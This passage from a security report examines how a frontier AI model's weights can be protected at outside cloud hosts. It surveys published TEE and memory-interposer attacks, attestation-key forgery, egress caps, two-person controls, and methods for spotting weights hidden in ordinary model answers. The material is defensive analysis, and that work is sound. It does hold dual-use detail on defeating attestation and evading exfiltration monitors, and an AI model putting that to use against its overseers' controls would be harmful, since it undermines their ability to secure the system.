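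*RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that a malicious hypervisor could influence the initial contents of the Reverse Map Table, which SEV-SNP uses to control access to memory pages. The attack works on AMD's Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and defeats every guarantee SEV-SNP offers.

The same ETH Zurich group disclosed Fabricked in April 2026. The attack targets the network that carries memory requests inside the processor. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the network's routing so that the security processor finished starting up without setting up the table properly. They could then read and change a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. According to the project's website, *Fabricked*, the attack succeeds every time and needs no code inside the victim's virtual machine.

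In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) also abused this internal network, tricking the security processor into writing values they chose. In November 2026 the Zurich researchers disclosed another such attack, described in XCA's *Mior* (2026). They redirected the security processor's reads and writes from main memory to a device they controlled. As with Fabricked, this let them read and modify protected memory and forge reports.

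Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor may not control the BIOS, but a cloud provider controls both on its own machines.

### Attacks on the processor core

StackWarp, an attack from the CISPA research centre in Germany, changes the flow of a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The attacker must control the host and run a program alongside the victim on the same processor core. *StackWarp* (2026) reports using the attack to reconstruct a 2,048-bit RSA private key, bypass the password checks for remote login and administrator commands, and run the attacker's code in the virtual machine's kernel, all without reading any plaintext from memory.

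That last result is the most serious for a model owner, because code in the kernel can do anything the virtual machine can do, and the launch digest does not show that the code is there.

*SKYFALL*, made public in the same week as Mior, recovers data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. It also extracts decrypted microcode (the low-level instructions that AMD uses to update a processor) and the contents of memory reserved for system management. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor but not of the BIOS.

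### The leaked root secret on Milan processors

AMD can normally fix a firmware flaw and then let customers check that a server has the fix. A paper published in May 2026 describes an attack that undermines this check on Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server processors, which were the first to support SEV-SNP.

AMD ties a chip's signing key to its firmware version by deriving every version of the key from one root secret in the chip. Leaving out that each layer of firmware has its own version number, the secret for version v is

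secret(v) = the root secret, hashed 255 − v times.

Because hashing works in only one direction, firmware at version 22 can hash its own secret once to obtain version 21's secret, but it cannot derive version 24's. Someone with the root secret can hash it 231 times to obtain version 24's secret, and can obtain the secret for any later version AMD might release in the same way.

Only code built permanently into the chip is supposed to handle the root secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered it from Milan processors using only software. Their attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace the server's firmware, which an administrator can do remotely through the baseboard management controller. Researchers had previously extracted such secrets from Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips by physically tampering with the power supply.

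An attacker who has the root secret can forge a report for any firmware version, and the report's signature will pass every check. The verifier in the earlier example caught a false version number by comparing it with AMD's certificate. It would accept this forgery, since AMD's certificate for version 24 is genuine and the attacker can calculate the matching key. Installing the latest firmware does not help, because the attacker may have taken the secret before the update and the secret never changes.

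The keys that AMD provides for individual cloud companies, called VLEKs, do not avoid the problem. Shen and Qin explain that these keys reach the chip through a channel protected by the chip's own versioned key.

AMD treated the two halves of the attack differently. In January 2026, Shen and Qin reported the first half, which runs their code on the security processor, and AMD published a security notice about it in May. In April, they reported the second half, which extracts the secret. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

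That answer is hard to accept because extracting the root secret defeats AMD's fix for the underlying flaw. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021, and its fix relied on the versioned keys to expose any server still running the old firmware. A lasting repair would need hardware changes, such as better write protection for the circuits that store the secret, and these can't be made to existing chips. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it is unclear whether it would work on later generations.

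### What AMD has fixed

| Attack | AMD processors | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherLeaks, 2021 | Those with SEV-ES or SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Private keys | Software guidance; ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 |
| Heracles, 2025 | Those with SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Kernel memory, keys, passwords | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 |
| RMPocalypse, 2025 | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Hypervisor | Defeat of all SEV-SNP guarantees | Firmware update |
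| StackWarp, January 2026 | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Host control and a program on the same core | A private key; code running in the virtual machine | Microcode update |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Confirmed on Zen 5; updates also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Host software | Reading and writing of memory; forged reports | Firmware update |
| Root secret, May 2026 | Zen 3 (Milan) | Host control and replacement of firmware | Root attestation secret; forged reports | None for the extraction |
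| Mior, November 2026 | EPYC server processors | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reading and writing of memory; forged reports | SEV firmware in August; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | EPYC server processors | Hypervisor | Data from inside the virtual machine | Microcode in August; platform firmware planned for November |

The updates for RMPocalypse, StackWarp and Fabricked raised the version number in the attestation report, so a verifier can refuse servers that lack them. The check works even against reports forged with Fabricked, because an unpatched chip can't sign with the newer version's key. This protection doesn't hold on Milan, because its root secret has leaked.

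A fix from AMD can take months to reach a server. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD's own updates for Mior and Skyfall date from 12 August 2026, but that AMD tells customers to get the BIOS update from their server maker. The owner of the weights therefore has to wait for AMD, the server maker and the cloud provider in turn. The Mior attack became public before the date when AMD planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware.

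More flaws of this kind are likely. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior each broke the set-up of the same table in a different way, which suggests that AMD's patches fixed individual flaws without removing their common cause. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious host, but the host configures parts of the hardware that the security processor depends on.

The published record of software attacks looks better for Intel's TDX, but part of the difference may come from which systems researchers have chosen to study. Gu and colleagues cite several studies that found flaws in TDX too.

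### Leaks that vendors leave to their customers

In some software attacks, the attacker infers a program's secrets from how it uses the processor, without breaking the encryption or the access rules. *TDXRay* (2026) does this on Intel TDX by tracing which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses. The researchers notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025 because these companies publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference.

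AMD says its threat model excludes this type of attack. In *SNPeek*, a notice about a toolkit for measuring such leaks, AMD called the techniques already known, documented and out of scope, but pointed to new protections in Zen 5. It said much the same about TDXRay in a notice of the same name and advised developers to use constant-time algorithms. Another attack, PowerHooK, recovered bytes of an encryption key from power readings. AMD responded that the researchers had found another way to exploit known weaknesses.

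Writing constant-time code is sound advice against leaks through timing and memory access, but it does not prevent leaks through ciphertext, since CipherLeaks recovered keys from such code.

A trace of memory accesses reveals which addresses a program read but not the data stored there. For a model owner, such a trace mainly threatens small secrets such as the data key, and perhaps the model's architecture, because the order and size of the accesses depend on it. It is much less suited to extracting two terabytes of weights.

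### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

In 2024 BadRAM showed that an attacker with brief physical access to the memory modules could make two addresses lead to the same place in memory and so get around SEV-SNP's access rules. BadRAM used this to forge attestation reports. Intel's SGX and TDX already had protections against the attack.

AMD did fix this vulnerability, even though the attack starts with physical access. Asad and colleagues explain that current firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts and records the completed check in the attestation report. A verifier should require the report to show that this check was completed.

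Battering RAM, an attack published in autumn 2025, uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The board costs about $50. It passes a check at start-up by behaving normally until the attacker switches it on, after which it redirects protected addresses. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack compromises Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

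According to KU Leuven (2025), the university of several of the paper's authors, maintenance staff or a government with access to the data centre could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

WireTap, from the same months, broke the protection of SGX with a passive attack. It recorded encrypted traffic between an Intel processor and its DDR4 memory and matched repeated ciphertexts to likely contents. Intel describes both WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, but that does not establish that newer servers are safe.

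### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* ended that hope four weeks after Battering RAM. Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the traffic of DDR5 memory, which current servers use, with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000, and they argue that a hobbyist could do the same. Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000.

In addition to having the equipment, the attacker must compromise the host's operating system kernel, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. An outside burglar would have trouble doing both, but the cloud provider already controls the building and the host software. A single corrupt employee with the right duties might control both too.

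The most damaging result was the recovery of Intel attestation keys from fully updated servers that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the best status available. Every SGX or TDX report from a machine depends on a key that Intel has certified for that machine. With that key, the researchers could sign any report they liked, even for a program running on a computer with no TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level.

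A customer that insists on the latest patches gains nothing against this. The stolen key comes from a machine that has them.

Chuang and colleagues tested what the forgeries could do to real software:

- **NVIDIA accelerators.** They attacked dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX. Using a genuine attestation report from an NVIDIA accelerator in a different computer, they ran GPU work with no protection while passing NVIDIA's check. One of the two applications was an interface for a language model.
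- **BuilderNet.** This service uses TDX to assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.
- **Secret Network.** They recovered the master key of this blockchain straight from a TEE, without needing to forge any report.

The researchers achieved the NVIDIA result without breaking an NVIDIA chip. Any link between the accelerator and the server depends on the processor's report, so the link could not be trusted once they could forge that report.

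They also tested an AMD Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding turned on. Ciphertext hiding does not cover the wires to the memory, and they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, again from constant-time code. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation keys, so the Intel result is more serious.

The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence at the time that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. None of the demonstrations involved taking a model's weights.

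### DDRop

TEE.fail reads memory traffic but doesn't alter it. In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google presented *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), an attack that alters DDR5 traffic with a device costing less than $200. The attack drops selected writes, leaving the old data in memory. Without a freshness check, the processor later reads that data as if it were current.

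The device runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and forced the researchers to slow the memory down, which a watchful operator might have noticed. The attacker again needs control of the host's software.

The DDRop attack on Intel TDX let researchers read a victim's private memory, switch a virtual machine into debug mode, and change the launch measurement so that a machine they controlled looked trustworthy. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), they showed the first two only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement does not seem to have that restriction. DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD.

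| Attack | TEEs affected | Physical access and equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to memory modules | Forged reports | AMD added a check at start-up |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Interposer | Secrets held in SGX | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Interposer, $50 | Altered or replayed protected memory | Out of scope |
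| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys on AMD | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer, under $200 | On TDX, private memory and forged measurements | The team coordinated disclosure with both; their threat models exclude physical attacks |

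### Should physical attacks be out of scope?

AMD and Intel both responded to TEE.fail by citing their existing threat models. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms that the attack succeeded and says it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such attacks out of scope.

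The vendors have a fair case, since they had published these limits years before the attacks. Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical access. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode updates cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors, and Sakurai likewise concludes that a fix requires changing the encryption hardware. Sakurai adds that large providers guard their data centres closely, which makes it harder to install an interposer.

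Chuang and colleagues respond that customers rely on TEEs for more than the vendors promise. Many blockchain services let anyone join with their own server, as long as it passes attestation, so the operator the TEE is meant to guard against also has physical access to the hardware. These services often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, but that argument fails when an attack costs under $1,000.

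A frontier model at a large cloud is less exposed than those services, because strangers can't bring their own machines. A model in a customer's own data centre is closer to the blockchain case, and one at a small host that rents its buildings falls in between.

RAND's 2024 scores for penetrating physical hardware security now look too low for TEEs on current servers. RAND gave its lowest score to every attacker class up to OC3, but every interposer in the table fits the budget of OC1, the amateurs. The locked door and the need to control the host still keep amateurs out. Bribery, which RAND's experts rated as likely to succeed from OC3 upwards, is one way to get someone through that door.

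Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure that they trust their cloud. In practice this comes close to the vendors' own position.

### What researchers have taken from accelerators

Before accelerators had a confidential mode, researchers could reconstruct neural networks by recording traffic on the memory and PCIe connections. Gu and colleagues cite two such studies, from 2020 and 2021, and expect encryption on both connections to make this much harder.

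One analysis of the H100 exposed no weights but measured how much the timing of transfers reveals. One test timed 4,394 transfers through the accelerator's control processor. The time revealed little about transfers of up to 256 bytes, but for 4,096 bytes it rose enough to indicate the size. The paper recommends that NVIDIA encrypt the metadata and either make the timing constant or add random noise to it.

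The study covered single H100s with drivers from 2024 and 2025, but not the links between accelerators or any Blackwell chip. Gu and colleagues also list attacks on NVIDIA GPUs through electromagnetic signals, shared caches, faulty separation between users and injected code. Most assume the attacker already shares the GPU with the victim, so they matter mainly after someone has broken into the virtual machine.

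Keys, prompts and weights have very different records:

| What leaks | From a processor's TEE | From a confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Many demonstrations, including attestation keys | None in this work; TEE.fail reused a genuine report from another GPU |
| Prompts and other inputs | CipherSteal (2025) recovered inputs to neural networks through ciphertext patterns | Sizes and metadata of some transfers, not contents |
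| Weights | HyperTheft (2024) extracted model weights through ciphertext patterns | None in this work |

HyperTheft shows the risk of relying too much on weights staying constant in memory. The intermediate results that a network calculates from them do change, and the ciphertext of those results can carry information about the weights. The attack targeted networks running in a processor's encrypted memory, where the ciphertext was visible, whereas a frontier model does most of its work in the accelerator's own memory.

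None of these researchers has publicly extracted a large model's weights from a confidential GPU. This offers only limited reassurance, because much of NVIDIA's system is closed to inspection and few outsiders have examined it. The GPU's protection also fails if the virtual machine's does, and Fabricked, Mior and DDRop all read the memory of protected virtual machines, though none was tested on a server running a frontier model. An owner should still treat a working attack on the virtual machine as a possible loss of the weights.

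### Patching, refusing chips and guarding the room

The owner's best defense against a malicious host is the minimum firmware version its verifier accepts. Each time AMD or Intel publishes a fix, the owner should ask every provider when it will install it, and set a date after which unpatched servers no longer get the key. If a provider has updated only 70 percent of a site's servers by that date, the owner loses 30 percent of its protected capacity there. It can use the unpatched servers for a model whose theft would matter less until the provider updates them.

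The owner should refuse Milan processors for any model it wants to protect from the provider, because no update makes them safe enough. The verifier can easily enforce this by rejecting Milan's key, since AMD certifies each processor family with a separate one. Rejecting that key also blocks reports forged with a Milan chip's root secret. If the owner can choose among AMD servers, it should choose Zen 5 and require ciphertext hiding. Avoiding servers with DDR4 prevents WireTap and the published form of Battering RAM, but not TEE.fail or DDRop.

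No processor now on the market is safe against someone who can fit an interposer, so the remaining defence is to control physical access to the server. If the verifier accepts only listed machines in secure places, as Chuang and colleagues also suggest, it will reject a key stolen from any other server, though a key stolen from a listed server will still work.

The owner therefore also needs to know when anyone opens a listed machine. Fitting a board under a memory module normally requires switching the server off, and a restarted server has to request the key again. The owner can compare these requests with the provider's repair orders and withhold the key from any server that went down without a repair order. An attacker could still fit the board during one of the many genuine repairs. For the most sensitive models, an observer who doesn't work for the provider should therefore watch each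 repair and inspect the memory slots before the server returns to service, so that the provider isn't checking its own work.

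## Limiting what can leave, and how many places hold a copy

An attacker who defeats a TEE can read the weights but still has to get them out of the data centre. The example model's weights take up 2 terabytes, while a typical answer to a user is a few kilobytes of text. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected area in a given time, can therefore stretch a theft over weeks or months while still letting answers through.

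### How long a theft takes under a cap

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the whole file takes

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Chance that nobody notices in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 39% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | Under 0.01% |

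The last column assumes the owner has a 5 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day. That figure is invented, but it illustrates why a cap needs to be combined with monitoring, since a patient thief who goes unnoticed will still get the weights eventually.

These times also apply only if the thief sends the file at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which would cut the 185 days to between 2 and 12. For the smallest version to still take 185 days to send, the owner would have to cap the connection at 10 kilobits per second. That is enough for about 300 tokens of plain text per second, far less than one busy server produces.

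### How much traffic a real service needs

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such caps in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He thought a company's best model might write roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, because a company expecting far more use would do better to spend the money training a better model. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave a 25 percent chance that caps could cheaply force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

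A popular model quickly exceeds that estimate. Suppose 1,000 serving units each generate 6,000 tokens per second, about the rate of the MiniMax test on one server, and each token takes 4 bytes. The service then generates a trillion tokens in two days and sends out 192 megabits per second. A single cap high enough for that traffic would let 2 terabytes out in 23 hours. Pictures, speech and the formatting around each message would require an even higher cap.

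Capping each site separately works better. If the same traffic is spread evenly over 20 sites, each needs about 10 megabits per second, and stealing the file from one site at that rate would take 19 days. A cap on each serving unit would increase that to more than two years. But an attacker who controls many units could take a different part of the file from each, so the owner also has to monitor the total leaving all of them.

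Compressing the answers allows lower caps. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model whose theft the owner could tolerate runs both inside and outside the protected area. The inner copy predicts each answer, so the servers send only what it fails to predict, and the outer copy restores the full text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind shrink familiar text to about a tenth of its size. Asking the model for a shorter version before compressing reduced the size to about 3 percent of the original. For the example service, that would be under 6 megabits per second in total.

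They also tested a far stricter limit, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and receives only ten bits. On the easier tests, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems it had failed and a larger model had solved. The small model did nearly as well on several tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from the extra thinking. With a cap this tight, users would therefore lose much of what they pay the stronger model for.

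### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A cap limits the volume of outgoing data but not its content, so an attacker who controls the serving software could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for this by running the model again and comparing the outputs. A model chooses each token partly at random, but if the servers take that randomness from a known starting number, a second server using the same number should choose almost the same tokens. Slight differences in the hardware's arithmetic cause some mismatches even when nothing is hidden, so an attacker could still hide a small amount of data.

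On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check left the attacker less than 0.5 percent of the traffic for smuggling out weights. If a 1-terabyte model sends out about 1 terabyte of data a day, stealing its weights would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The checking server can process a finished answer much faster than the first server wrote it. But it also needs the weights, so the owner has to protect another copy, preferably on separate hardware with different software.

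*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the alarm by letting the owner check after every response, for as long as the service runs, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token still went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, the example service would take almost three years to leak the full 2 terabytes, but a 256-bit key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens. This is one more reason to erase the data key as soon as a machine has loaded the weights.

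### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the environments that hold its weights, but gave no figure for the caps and called them more experimental than its other measures. The company expected the caps to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting limits had already helped by forcing staff to learn how data was leaving the company's systems. Anthropic also saw the caps as a step towards networks with no outside connection, in case it ever needs them.

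Anthropic's later *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how hard that step is. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less work into the corresponding physical security.

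Anthropic had also built a prototype that checks whether answers on its live service come from a particular set of weights. As part of that work, it began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already caught one rare, harmless fault. These are the company's own accounts, and they don't show how well the controls would work against a skilled attacker.

### Who enforces the cap

A cap works only if the attacker cannot change it. If the serving program enforces the cap, whoever takes over the TEE can switch it off. A cap in the provider's network settings holds against an outside hacker who has broken into the serving program, but one of the provider's network administrators could lift it.

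Greenblatt proposed cables that physically cannot carry data faster than a set rate, with splitters that feed several independent monitors. The draft SL5 standard also calls for hardware to enforce the limit. On rented machines, the provider owns the cables, so the owner of the weights would need its own network equipment at the edge of a separate room and regular checks that nobody has added another cable. The storage network and the servers' management controllers need limits too, since either could carry the weights out.

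Caps on outbound data suit sites that only serve a model. A training site may have to send whole checkpoints elsewhere, and a cap low enough to stop a thief would also block those transfers. Caps don't prevent someone from physically carrying out a disk that holds the weights.

### Keeping fewer copies

Once the weights are removed from a site, its technicians, administrators and suppliers can no longer reach them. The easiest copies to delete are those not being used to serve users, such as old checkpoints, forgotten backups and files kept ready at standby sites. A standby site can receive the 2-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit connection in 27 minutes, so deleting its copy delays a move there by only about half an hour.

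Closing sites that serve users has a bigger drawback, because users far from the remaining sites wait longer for a response. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a site 10,000 kilometres away adds at least 100 milliseconds before an answer begins. Someone chatting with the model would hardly notice, but an AI agent that calls the model 200 times in a row would take at least 20 seconds longer.

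A service with fewer sites also needs more spare capacity. To survive the loss of any one site, a service spread evenly over 20 sites needs about 5 percent more capacity than it uses, while one with five sites needs 25 percent more. Each of the five sites sends four times as much traffic as each of the 20. With a single cap per site, the minimum time needed to steal the weights therefore falls from 19 days to less than five, so an owner that concentrates its traffic should cap each room or serving unit separately.

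Restricting only the strongest model to selected facilities limits these drawbacks, but customers who must keep their data in a country without such a facility would have to use a weaker model.

| Measure | Latency | Capacity | Regional availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites | At least 1 millisecond per extra 100 km | More spare machines; less room to shift traffic | Some regions lose local service |
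| Strongest model only at selected sites | The same, for that model only | Other sites can't help when demand for it jumps | Weaker models only in some regions |
| Two-person approval of new copies | None once the machine is running | New machines start later | New regions open later |
| Wiping retired machines | None | Lost disks, and some time out of service | None |

### Two people for each new copy

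Anthropic has a two-person rule for access to weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

People can't approve every automatic restart this way. The 1,000-unit service restarts about six units an hour, and anyone who had to approve them all would soon stop reading the requests. Two people could instead approve a limit for each site, say 50 units, and the key management system could release keys automatically up to that limit. A 51st running copy would need a new approval. To keep the count accurate, the owner must confirm that the old machine has stopped before its replacement gets a key.

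Such approvals bind only people who go through the owner's system, not a provider's engineer who can copy memory directly.

### Retired machines and failed disks

When a machine leaves service, destroying the key makes its encrypted files unreadable but does not protect decrypted copies of the weights. Accelerator memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but any decrypted weights that the serving software saved to disk will remain. The owner should forbid such copies, and have the disk destroyed if it cannot rule them out. Destruction is especially important for a failed disk, which may no longer respond to an erase command even though a laboratory could still read it.

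Destroying disks means paying for replacements the manufacturer might otherwise have supplied under warranty. The owner should also match each disk's serial number to a record of its destruction, because a disk that goes missing during a repair looks much like one a technician threw away.

### Cages, sensors and escorts

A locked cage around the servers keeps out other customers and any provider staff who don't need to be there. If the provider holds the key, the cage mainly helps to record who went in. The model's owner can hold the key instead, but then the provider's technicians need the owner's permission to enter, and repairs take longer.

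Tamper sensors can report an opened server or a cut seal. They should send alarms directly to the owner, because the provider runs the servers' management controllers and could suppress an alarm that passes through them. The serving unit should also stop and erase its weights when a sensor trips, so a faulty sensor will sometimes take a healthy machine out of service.

Requiring escorts for maintenance would reduce capacity only slightly. Suppose the service runs on 2,000 servers and each needs one repair a year, or about 38 repairs a week. If escorts came once a week and failed servers stayed off until then, about 1 percent of the servers would be out of use on average. The loss would be somewhat larger if servers ran in pairs and one failure idled both. Escorts also need to know what a memory interposer looks like, or their presence will achieve little.

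Greenblatt's version goes much further. In his proposal, the data centre has a single entrance, and nothing leaves except people, whom guards search and scan. Maintenance staff work in groups of five and watch one another. An owner could do this at a purpose-built site, but it would hardly be feasible in a hall where other customers' technicians come and go all day.

Anthropic added a goal for data-centre physical security to its roadmap in October 2026. It said this security matters more as it builds its own sites and rents more bare-metal servers. The wider programme has a target date of July 2027.

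### What a contract can and cannot secure

In 2025 Anthropic published a short list of requirements for third-party partners, including role-based access, code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders and approval controls for deploying models. The list also requires "logical separation", meaning software settings keep the weights apart from other customers' data, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for physical separation. It doesn't mention egress limits or cages, but it may be incomplete, and Anthropic has not published the contracts behind it.

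A contract can provide many protections that technology can't. It can let the owner's inspectors enter without notice, set deadlines for installing firmware updates, forbid the provider to move servers or bring in subcontractors without permission, and require it to report a break-in within hours. The owner should also be able to leave the provider quickly, because a right to inspect is of little use if the owner finds a problem and has no capacity elsewhere.

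Liability gives the provider a reason to be careful but does not bring the weights back. If liability were capped at a hypothetical $100 million, the owner could recover at most about 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing for research and future models in half a year. The owner would also have to prove which host lost the weights. To help trace a leak, the owner could put a different hidden mark in the weights at each site. Brown and colleagues found that hidden marks were an efficient and reasonably robust way to trace a stolen model.

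A contract will not stop a bribed technician who has decided to break it, and it does not override a secret order from the host country's authorities. If such an order is the main worry, the owner has to host its most sensitive model in another country.

### CloakLM

Caps and cages leave the weights readable in the accelerator's memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) is designed to make a stolen copy of that memory hard to use. Serving software normally places weights in long, orderly stretches, so someone who captures the raw bytes can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2-megabyte pages around the memory, while the serving program keeps a map of their locations. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity of the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying memory over that link.

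Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and found no measurable slowdown in serving when they shuffled the memory pages only occasionally. Loading took 9 to 36 seconds longer, depending on the model. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a raw copy of ordinary memory in about eight hours, but with CloakLM they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. Their other test only simulated a device on the PCIe link and targeted a small image classifier. The rebuilt classifier's accuracy fell from about 90 percent to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

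The stated aim is to make rebuilding a model cost more than training an equivalent one. The tests show only that particular existing attacks failed, which falls well short of demonstrating that. The weights stay unencrypted, and Jain and colleagues expect determined attackers to adapt.

CloakLM also depends on the server's operating system and hypervisor being trustworthy, so it does not protect against a provider that uses its control of them to read the map. It could help protect the plaintext memory of an H100 or B200 from a physical probe, but the tests did not combine it with NVIDIA's confidential mode. An owner could use it as an extra low-overhead layer, without counting it as one of the independent layers that RAND requires.

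### The secure weight module

A more ambitious proposal is to build a sealed device, of the kind RAND's SL5 allows, that runs the model but cannot output the weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked a "secure weight module" eighth in importance among the field's priorities and confidential computing fourth.

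The module would store the weights in write-once memory. Inputs and outputs would stay in a separate area, and fixed circuits would connect the two so that no instruction could copy weights across. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers for an attacker to take over. A separate monitor would check that the chip performs only valid operations, and the enclosure would erase the module's secrets if someone tried to open it. With so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the design has certain security properties. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

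So far it is a research plan. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against leading states would take 18 months to four years, and they think the complete module is several years from production. They suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent.

Size is a difficulty because the example model fills the memory of at least 11 B200s. The enclosure would have to hold much of a rack, or several modules would have to exchange data over protected links. Technicians could not open a sealed unit to replace one failed part. Fixed circuits also make it harder to change a model's design later.

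The module would still have to give answers, so it would not prevent distillation. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest returning less detailed output, adding a controlled amount of noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. But no body of research yet shows how much a model's answers can safely reveal.

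## Judging the level reached today

A model owner with attestation checks, key controls, caps and cages in place may want to state which security level it has reached, but there is no agreed way to test such a claim. Gekker and colleagues note that auditors and regulators lack practical methods for confirming that a company complies with any of the main AI security frameworks, including RAND's levels. Some of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper.

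### How an assessor can test a claim

An assessor first has to establish which model, sites, attackers and period the claim covers. A company could honestly report SL3 for its own network while one of its hosts is at SL2. The deployment's overall level is the lowest level among its sites.

The assessor then checks each requirement against evidence. Gekker and colleagues want auditors to test what a company has built as well as read its documents. For example, if a policy allows only approved machines to receive the key, the auditor should send the key service a false attestation report and check whether it withholds the key.

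An audit's result depends on which sites the auditor visits. If one of 20 sites is weak, an auditor who visits five at random has a 75 percent chance of missing it. Starting with the newest hosts and those that rely most on subcontractors is better than choosing at random.

Mock attacks come last, and ordinary ones are much too small. An OC3 operation, the kind SL3 should stop, has ten professionals working for several months. Over four months they would put in about 170 person-weeks, whereas three testers hired for two weeks put in six. Matching an OC4 operation would take 5,200 person-weeks.

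Even a run of failed attacks proves less than it seems to. If ten independent attempts fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26 percent per attempt, because

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

It would take 14 failures to support a claim, at the usual 95 percent confidence, that the chance is below 20 percent.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments run or support some of these attacks, since governments know more about how other states operate. They also recommend separating auditors from consultants, and studying whether different assessors reach the same verdict and whether companies that score well have fewer break-ins.

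### A multi-cloud deployment against SL3 and SL4

The table applies RAND's main conditions to a frontier model served from several commercial clouds. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, because its hosting is the best documented. Verdicts marked as inferences rest on how companies build or sell the service, without a direct statement or test of the condition.

| Level | Condition | Verdict | Evidence | Inference? |
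|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Two independent layers of defence, each able to hold alone | Not publicly known | Anthropic lists many controls but has published no test of one with another removed | No |
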